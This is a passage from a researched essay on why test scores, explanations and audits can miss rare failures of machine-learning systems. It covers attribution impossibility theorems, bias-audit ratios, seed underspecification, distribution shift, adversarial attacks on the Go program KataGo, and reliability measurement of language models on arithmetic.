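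An engineer comparing both models might notice a difference of that size, but nobody with only the second model would know that a third of a point reflected a flood. SHAP values are also usually estimated from a sample of feature combinations, and the sampling error could easily be larger than that difference.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that SHAP and similar methods can be unreliable even about the input being explained. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over the background data. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model itself only adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated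 Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input.

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income alone, an applicant earning $40,000 scores 60, and the background average is 50. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets +10 however the model behaves at nearby incomes. A small raise might improve the applicant's score in one model and lower it in another, but income gets +10 in both, so the applicant can't learn from the attribution whether a raise would help.

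Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this. For any behavior near the input and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both, by adjusting its outputs farther away. They assume that

- the feature can vary continuously around the input,
- the background data include values outside the neighborhood in question, and
- the class of possible models is rich enough to contain simple functions made of linear pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

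The conclusion concerns a user who decides between two hypotheses from the attribution alone, for example whether or not a model's output depends on a watermark in an X-ray. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of flagging a model that does depend on it, and specificity is the lowest probability of clearing a model that doesn't. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

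which a user could match by ignoring the attribution and guessing at random. If the user flags every model that depends on the watermark with at least 90% probability, there is some model that ignores the watermark and gets flagged just as often.

This is a worst-case result over a rich class of models. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, and it doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always succeed when the neighborhood is small enough, but gradients give no information about the model's behavior farther from the input. SHAP picks up a little about that distant behavior, which makes it less reliable near the input.

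Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages, because a worst case might never occur in practice. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets (five tabular and three image) and explained 20 test examples per network. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

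SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. However, the image test treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a radiologist looking for a chest tube would look at a whole patch.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model directly. Suppose its output can't change faster than some rate $L$ as the feature changes, $\delta$ is the width of the neighborhood, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change that matters. Then $n$ queries at random points detect a dependence with probability at least

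$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raise a false alarm. This is the formula for the chance of catching a failure in $n$ tests, with $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ in place of the failure rate. The limit on steepness guarantees that an important change takes up at least that share of the neighborhood. If the dam's gates could open only gradually as conditions changed, the trouble would begin to show in winds short of a gale. The second model jumps, so it offers no such warning.

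For ten watermark pixels and a limit of $L=1$, about 20,000 queries give over 90% sensitivity, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The method also examines only the neighborhood the user chose.

A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), calls its result bleaker because standard attribution fails even on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which Bilodeau and colleagues do not. Grouping suits the dam, where wind, level and inflow matter only in combination, but the engineer would still have to explain a reading on which that combination affects the output.

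### The arithmetic of a bias audit

A bias audit covers many decisions, but it still leaves inputs outside those decisions unexamined. Auditors of hiring tools commonly compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects. The selection-rate ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

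Suppose a tool screens 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 1,500 (30%) from the first and 1,450 (29%) from the second. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.29/0.30, or about 0.967, so the tool passes easily.

Suppose the tool also rejects every applicant who has only one name, as many Indonesians do, because it treats the empty surname box as an unfinished form. It rejects five well-qualified people in the second group for this reason, which lowers that group's rate to 28.9% and the ratio to about 0.963. If the tool's decisions were independent, chance alone would typically change the number selected from that group by about 32 from one batch of applicants to the next, so nobody could notice the missing five. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the tool wrongly rejected more than 250 people in the second group.

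If the five belonged to the first group instead, the ratio would rise to about 0.970 and the tool would look fairer. If the tool wrongly rejected half of the people it should have selected in each group, the ratio would stay at 0.967. The measure compares outcomes between groups and is not designed to count errors. An auditor could expose the surname fault by treating people with one surname as a separate group, but would first have to think of doing so.

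The ratio also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. If a similar tool decided who gets an ambulance, five callers could die after being wrongly rejected, and the ratio would still round to 0.96.

Bias audits are good at finding broad disparities. If the tool selected 30% of one group and 20% of the other, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.67. With 5,000 applicants in each group, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Explanations of single decisions could easily fail to reveal this disparity, since each might contain a plausible reason for the rejection, such as a gap in employment.

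An audit that pools different kinds of decisions can miss even a broad disparity. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Pooling is one way this could happen. If a tool selects 40% of one group for management jobs and 20% for warehouse jobs, and does the reverse for another group, the groups can both have an overall selection rate of 30%. The ratio of their selection rates is then 1 overall but 0.5 for management jobs.

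### What the audit and explanation laws address

Laws that require audits or explanations mostly address unfair treatment of individuals and groups. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion without a bias audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the world's first law to require companies to commission and publish such audits for commercial products. The audits measure only disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes between groups, and only by race and gender.

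A December 2025 state audit found enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In Illinois, by contrast, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

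The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind in part. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission wouldn't change how the ratio is calculated, but employers may have less reason to calculate it.

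Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask the organization that made the decision what role a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This helps someone who has lost a loan or a job understand and contest the decision. The right covers one person's case after the decision has been made, so it isn't a check for failures that haven't happened yet. The Act has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

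Article 86 refers to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for those systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing.

### Models that a person can read whole

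The two-model argument depends on the engineer seeing the models only through explanations of single decisions. Someone who could read each model completely would find that only one contains the rule about gales in a drought, even before such a gale occurred.

A medical project in the mid-1990s shows what reading a model can achieve. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of risk factors. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

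The project had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

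A held-out test could not have exposed the problem with this rule. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule made predictions about them more accurate.

The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, whose weight for asthma anyone could see and change.

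Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a kind of model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\ne j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $y$ indicates whether the patient died, and $g$ converts the predicted probability to a scale on which effects add up. Each curve can be drawn as a graph and each pair as a colored map, and the whole pneumonia model has 56 of these plots. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

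The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it. Other graphs showed lower risk for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these results too. The 1990s rules had not covered chest pain. A conference abstract on this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that the researchers recognized the wider problem only when they saw the modern readable model.

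Reading the graphs worked here partly because they are the model, rather than a summary of it. They also cover inputs that no patient in the data has. Each term in such a model uses at most two features, so the model can't contain the dam's defect in isolation. Wind, level and inflow can each be dangerous or safe, which makes eight combinations. If two models of this kind differ in one of the eight, they must also differ in at least one other, so an isolated fault that needs three conditions at once is impossible. The drawback is that the model also can't learn a real danger that depends on exactly three conditions.

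The doctors' knowledge mattered just as much, because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the graph immediately looked wrong to them. Someone without medical training might have accepted it as a discovery. The defect was also easy to find, since asthma is common and a local explanation of any asthmatic patient's low score might have pointed to it. The case is therefore strong evidence that explanations can reveal a dangerous shortcut, but weaker evidence that they can reveal defects that need a rare combination of conditions.

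It is also hard to extend to models that work with images or language, which don't have 46 named features that a doctor can review one by one. A global explanation of those models has to be a summary, which can hide some of their behavior. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows a model's average output for each value of one feature. To plot a driver's age in an insurance model, the software substitutes each age in turn into every customer's record and averages the predictions.

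In the dam example, a plot for wind speed would rise by about 1 percentage point at gale speeds, because one record in 100 comes from a drought. This rise is three times as large as the trace in the SHAP score, and it would appear even if the data contained no gales, as long as someone extended the plot to gale speeds. But such a small rise would still look harmless.

Someone who wants to hide a bias can also exploit the averaging, as Huang and Hooker explain in an article for the Wharton School. Substituting ages creates combinations that rarely occur, such as a very young driver with decades of experience. In research with a colleague, they altered an insurance model mainly on such combinations. The plot then looked neutral on age, although predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. Huang and Hooker recommend checking the model's actual outputs for defined groups of customers.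 This would expose the age bias but could still miss a failure that affects one customer in a million.

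## Experiments that change the data or the opponent a system was tested on

The dam's faulty controller is an invented example. To find out whether ordinary training produces similar faults, researchers take systems with good test scores, change the data or the opponent, and test the systems again.

### Retraining a model with a new random seed

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which a neural network starts training. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed over another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for underspecification directly by training the same model many times, usually changing only the seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave each copy a stress test, a set of inputs designed to probe some behavior that matters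 in use.

The main image experiment used 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a much larger model that had already learned from 300 million other images, each trained further on ImageNet. Some stress tests used the standard test photographs with heavy simulated damage. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, followed in parentheses by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

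| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The evidence of underspecification is the spread in scores among the copies of ResNet-50, which was about 24 times as large on pixelated photographs as on standard ones. A copy two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5% of the pixelated photographs right, and a copy two below would get about 15%. The copies' scores on standard photographs barely predicted which copies would do better on pixelated ones. The drop in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% on pixelated photographs isn't evidence of underspecification, because it affected every copy.

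Accuracy varied little on ObjectNet, but two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of standard photographs of the same kinds of object. For BiT, a larger and more accurate model, the figures were 25% and 9%. A quarter of BiT's answers on the new photographs therefore still depended on an arbitrary choice.

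D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments on medical models. They trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, or retinal damage from diabetes, using images from four types of camera. The copies differed more from one another on images from a fifth type than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because the fifth type had only 287 test examples, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. They also found two copies that gave about equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

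The results for skin conditions were weaker. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers called these results exploratory. They also built 1,000 formulas that predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All the formulas did about equally well on British people, and their ranking in that group had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds.

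For language, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and then trained each copy further in 20 different ways, which gave 100 models. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, every model's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. For the stress test, the researchers measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They did this for many professions and compared the gaps with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and the ordinary test scores gave little indication of which.

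### The same problem in an epidemic forecast

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example that is simple enough to work through by hand. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\left(\beta\frac{S}{N}-\frac{1}{D}\right)I.$$

Here $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious, and $\beta$ is the number of people each infected person infects per day when nobody is immune. Early in the epidemic, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. We can estimate this difference from the early data, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

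Suppose infections are growing by about 10% a day. Both $\beta=0.2$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.6$ with $D=2$ fit this growth equally well. The share of people infected at the peak is $1-(1+\ln R)/R$, where $R=\beta D$. In the first case $R$ is 2 and the peak is about 15% of the population, while in the second $R$ is 1.2 and the peak is about 1.5%. A city of a million people would have to prepare for either 150,000 simultaneous infections or 15,000, and it couldn't tell which from the early data.

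In the researchers' simulation, a program estimated both numbers from early data. Its forecast depended on its starting guess for $D$, and some forecasts fitted the data identically but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists avoid this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

The image and language experiments probably understate the variety of models that fit the data, because changing the random seed produces only a few of them. But most of the differences were a few percentage points of accuracy. The experiments show that some of a model's behavior depends on chance in ordinary training, but they don't show that chance determines whether a model fails catastrophically.

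### New hospitals and new regions

Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a collection of ten data sets, around changes that arise naturally when people use a model in a new place or at a later time, rather than artificial changes such as pixelating a photograph.

In one of the ten datasets, a model classifies buildings and land use in satellite images into 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Accuracy on the later images was 55.3% for the Americas but 32.8% for Africa, which had far fewer images in the data. Another dataset contains small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the model must decide whether each patch contains a tumor. Koh and colleagues train the model on patches from some of the hospitals and test it on patches from another. The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, which a pathologist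 can allow for but a model may not.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many kinds of model on the tissue data. Models that were right on about 95% of patches from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on patches from the new one. Half of the patches contain a tumor, so the worst of these models did no better than chance. A hospital could not have predicted this from their original test scores.

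WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a new setting lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which the change lowered it substantially. They describe others where it did not, including recognizing objects for driving in different locations and classifying Yelp reviews written by different users. They also report that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. In earlier work they cite, a method that made models more robust on a standard image collection consistently made them less robust on satellite images.

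### When test accuracy does predict accuracy elsewhere

The tissue result was an exception in Miller and colleagues' study, whose main finding supports the use of benchmarks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and scored each on familiar data and on data from a different source. For most pairs of data sets, models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the new data, and the relation was very regular.

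The regularity appears after a change of scale. The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, which spreads out the scores near 100%. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b.$$

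For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores. For 162 models tested on the satellite data, each scored on its worst region, it accounted for 98.4%. Training a model for longer, using more data or changing its settings generally moved it along the line rather than off it.

Existing theory guarantees only that a model's accuracy changes by no more than the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data could have any accuracy from 65% to 100% on the new data. The measured lines predicted accuracy far more precisely, so a developer who has no data from the new setting has good reason to choose the model with the best test score.

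A predictable loss can still be large. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, the relation gives the following error rates.

| Errors on familiar data | Errors on new data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 4 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 |

Better models make fewer errors in both settings, but their test scores understate their error rates by a larger factor. With these values, a model with a nearly perfect test score would fail 18 times as often as the score implied.

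Miller and colleagues found that the trend was weak or absent for the tissue data, for some kinds of artificial damage, especially random noise added to small pictures, and for one way of dividing a set of wildlife photographs. On another division of those photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest. The variation in the tissue results remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Training on deliberately altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

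These findings fit with the seed experiments better than they first seem to, because Miller and colleagues compared models over a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost the same accuracy. BiT outscored ResNet-50 on all six tests in the table above, as the line predicts, but copies of each model still differed from one another. A test score is therefore useful for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but much less useful for choosing between two strong ones.

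### Patients hidden inside the average

Each point on Miller and colleagues' lines is an average over all the new data, so a group of patients for whom the trend runs the other way could go unnoticed. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo also argue that the trend may partly reflect how researchers choose benchmarks. As Stanford HAI explains their argument, if every shortcut in the training data also works in the new data, models that use shortcuts do well on both, and the benchmark can't distinguish them from models that have learned the task properly. Salaudeen and Koyejo call such a benchmark misspecified for this purpose and advise researchers to favor benchmarks on which the trend does not hold.

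Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, then searched existing benchmarks for hidden groups. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Overall, the models behaved as Miller and colleagues would expect, with a correlation of 0.86 between accuracy on familiar and new images. The researchers then had a program look for the subset $s$ of a given size $k$ that made the correlation as low as possible:

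$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{familiar accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on } s\big)\quad\text{with } |s|=k.$$

Models that did better on the original hospitals' images tended to do worse on a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the new collection (correlation −0.60).

Because a search through so many images might find such a subset by luck, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation using others. The result held, though less strongly, when the two groups had entirely different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search hadn't just collected hard cases. The size of the reversed subset varied a lot between data sets. For one of the hospitals in the tissue data it was 60,000 of 146,722 patches, but in a collection of drawings and photographs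 the search found only 250 of 3,929 images.

Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower in each data set. Such a correlation is a loose tendency across hundreds or thousands of models and doesn't mean that the top model comes last. The measured result is therefore weaker than the quotation, although a hospital would still want to know about it.

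The size of the subset also limits how much worse a model can do on it. If one model beats another on the new images overall but does worse on the 77%, it must more than make up the loss on the remaining 23%. A gain of 20 points on the 23% adds 4.6 points to overall accuracy, so the model can lose at most about 6 points on the 77%. The loss on a small subset can be much larger. A model could fail on every patient in a group that makes up 1% of the images and still have higher overall accuracy if it gained slightly more than one point on everyone else.

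The affected patients are harder to identify. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected images, only modestly more than the 61% of all the new images. An auditor who divided patients by that label would therefore see only a weak form of the problem.

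Salaudeen and colleagues also tried to explain what the selected images in other data sets had in common. They had AI models caption the images and then propose descriptions that fitted the selected ones better than the rest. For wildlife photographs the descriptions included frost, motion blur and glare, which sounds plausible, but the method was not reliable overall. The researchers point out that models can use features that people can't perceive, such as whatever allows an AI system to predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. If a defect depends on such a feature, it may be impossible to describe in ordinary words.

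### Newer models

ResNet-50 and BERT are now old, so the findings about them may not apply to current systems. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated part of their study with vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can classify images without training on the particular task. The reversal disappeared, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the subsets where the older models had shown negative ones.

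That result supports broader training, but the experiment may not have compared familiar data with unfamiliar data. The models may have trained on both the images treated as familiar and those treated as new, since many of the collections are public, or they may have trained on neither. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as evidence that such models are robust to shortcuts. A fair test would need images that were unpublished when the models were trained.

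Training methods designed to handle new settings have a mixed record. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts how an earlier benchmark, DomainBed, tested 14 such methods under the same conditions and found that most of their reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. The 2026 paper similarly compares nine methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound. It includes tests with damaged or missing inputs, which earlier evaluations of these methods had left out. A failed microphone on a robot is an ordinary problem, so the lack of such tests until 2026 suggests that researchers had yet to cover much of the range of possible changes.

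### A Go program and the opponents trained to beat it

All the test inputs so far were collected or altered without any particular model in mind, but an opponent can look for inputs on which one particular system fails. In a mathematical analysis of a simple version of this, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the inputs, designed for one trained network, could roughly triple that network's error while hardly affecting an equally accurate network trained from different random numbers.

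A much more dramatic case comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, is far stronger than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

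Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's internal numbers. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

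The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

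A new attacker trained against the repaired program found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, far above human strength, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it plays ordinary Go badly.

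People can also copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the ring strategy against several other leading Go programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as simple enough for an amateur.

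KataGo had been public for about three years by then, and many professionals used it to analyze their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's own estimates gave no useful warning either. For most of a losing game, it typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

After finding the weakness, the researchers compared the network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, where only one position had a complete ring. A few components in one layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no such pattern. This is a promising lead on the cause, but the researchers knew to compare complete and broken rings only because the attacker had already used rings to beat KataGo.

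### How the defenses fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. This worked against the existing attacker, which lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense in later versions of KataGo, along with two other defenses. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, because KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged groups of stones too locally. New attackers beat all three, though some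 did so only when the program searched relatively little.

| Defense | New attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
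| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploited a new kind of weakness. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbade the recapture it needed. Most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the ring. These versions look similar to people and are about equally easy for them to stop, but the defended programs had apparently learned to resist particular rings rather than rings in general. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that chooses moves differently.

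The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the new ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They tested versions from 2024 or earlier, so the win rates don't describe the strongest programs available now.

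Go should have been a favorable case for robustness, because the program was far better than any human, its opponent could only make legal moves, and its training consisted entirely of contests. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that enough average skill removes severe weaknesses by itself. It is weaker evidence about systems trained in other ways, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

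### From a failure to a failure rate

The researchers in these experiments picked conditions they expected to cause failures, or searched for ones that did, and then measured how often the system failed under them. How often a system fails in use also depends on how common those conditions are, as with the camera's night pictures. ResNet-50 got about 80% of heavily pixelated photographs wrong, but a stress test can't show how common such damage is in any application, and D'Amour and colleagues did not measure that.

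The dangerous positions became more common in KataGo's games while the program stayed the same. In its first three years, hardly anyone seems to have used the ring strategy against it, so it lost few games, if any, because of the weakness. After the researchers published the strategy, a skilled player who had studied it could win more than nine games in ten.

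## Experiments on language models and agents with near-perfect or rising scores

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models fail at school arithmetic word problems, a task they have nearly mastered. Measuring a failure rate requires a defined population of inputs, and arithmetic provides one because a program can generate thousands of problems and calculate the right answers. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or 10 failures in a million queries, compared with 1,000 failures for a model with 99.9% accuracy.

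### One fraction behind most of a model's failures

GSM8K is a benchmark of arithmetic word problems on which the best models score almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues turned nine such problems into templates with variable names, objects and numbers, which gave about 100,000 variants of each. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort.

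In one variant, Jamie juggles 168 balls at a circus. Half are golf balls, 2/7 of the golf balls are blue, and the task is to find the number of blue golf balls. The model gpt-oss-20b correctly calculated that there were 84 golf balls, but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The template allows 31 values for the second fraction. If the failures were spread evenly, each value would account for about 3% of them, but variants with 2/7 accounted for about 82%. The other two models had similar weak points on other templates.

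| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures with that value | Share if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 2/7 of the chosen balls are blue | 82% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mixing sugar and water | One part water | 86% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvesting fruit | A field of 35 units | 81% | 11% |

The Qwen model often converted cups of water into teaspoons, which the problem did not require. Gemini repeatedly multiplied 35 by 43 and got 1,495 instead of 1,505. A tester would have had no reason to suspect 2/7 more than 3/7, or a field of 35 more than one of 40. Anyone who read gpt-oss-20b's working on Jamie's problem would see the mistake, but its working on variants with other fractions would mostly look correct.

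Language models often vary their answers to a repeated question, so Kim and colleagues collected several answers to each problem and took the most common one, counting a tie as a failure. This majority voting removes occasional errors but makes frequent ones more likely. If a model gets a problem right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among 15 answers will be right 95% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, that falls to 5%.

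On the fruit problems, Gemini's failure rate fell from 0.87% with four votes to 0.13% with eight, but only to 0.095% with sixteen. The remaining failures were more concentrated on a few values.

### How the cross-entropy method finds the failures

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million random queries. Importance sampling could reduce that number by drawing more of the problems that cause failures, but nobody knew in advance to draw more problems with 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns what to draw from the failures themselves:

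1. Draw a batch of problems, at first giving every value of each variable the same probability.
2. Keep the problems that the model gets wrong.
3. For each value, calculate the share $s$ of these failures that contain it, with weights that correct for any value the sampling already favors.
4. Move that value's probability $q$ a tenth of the way toward $s$, and draw the next batch.

The update in the last step is

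$$q_{\text{new}}=0.9\,q_{\text{old}}+0.1\,s.$$

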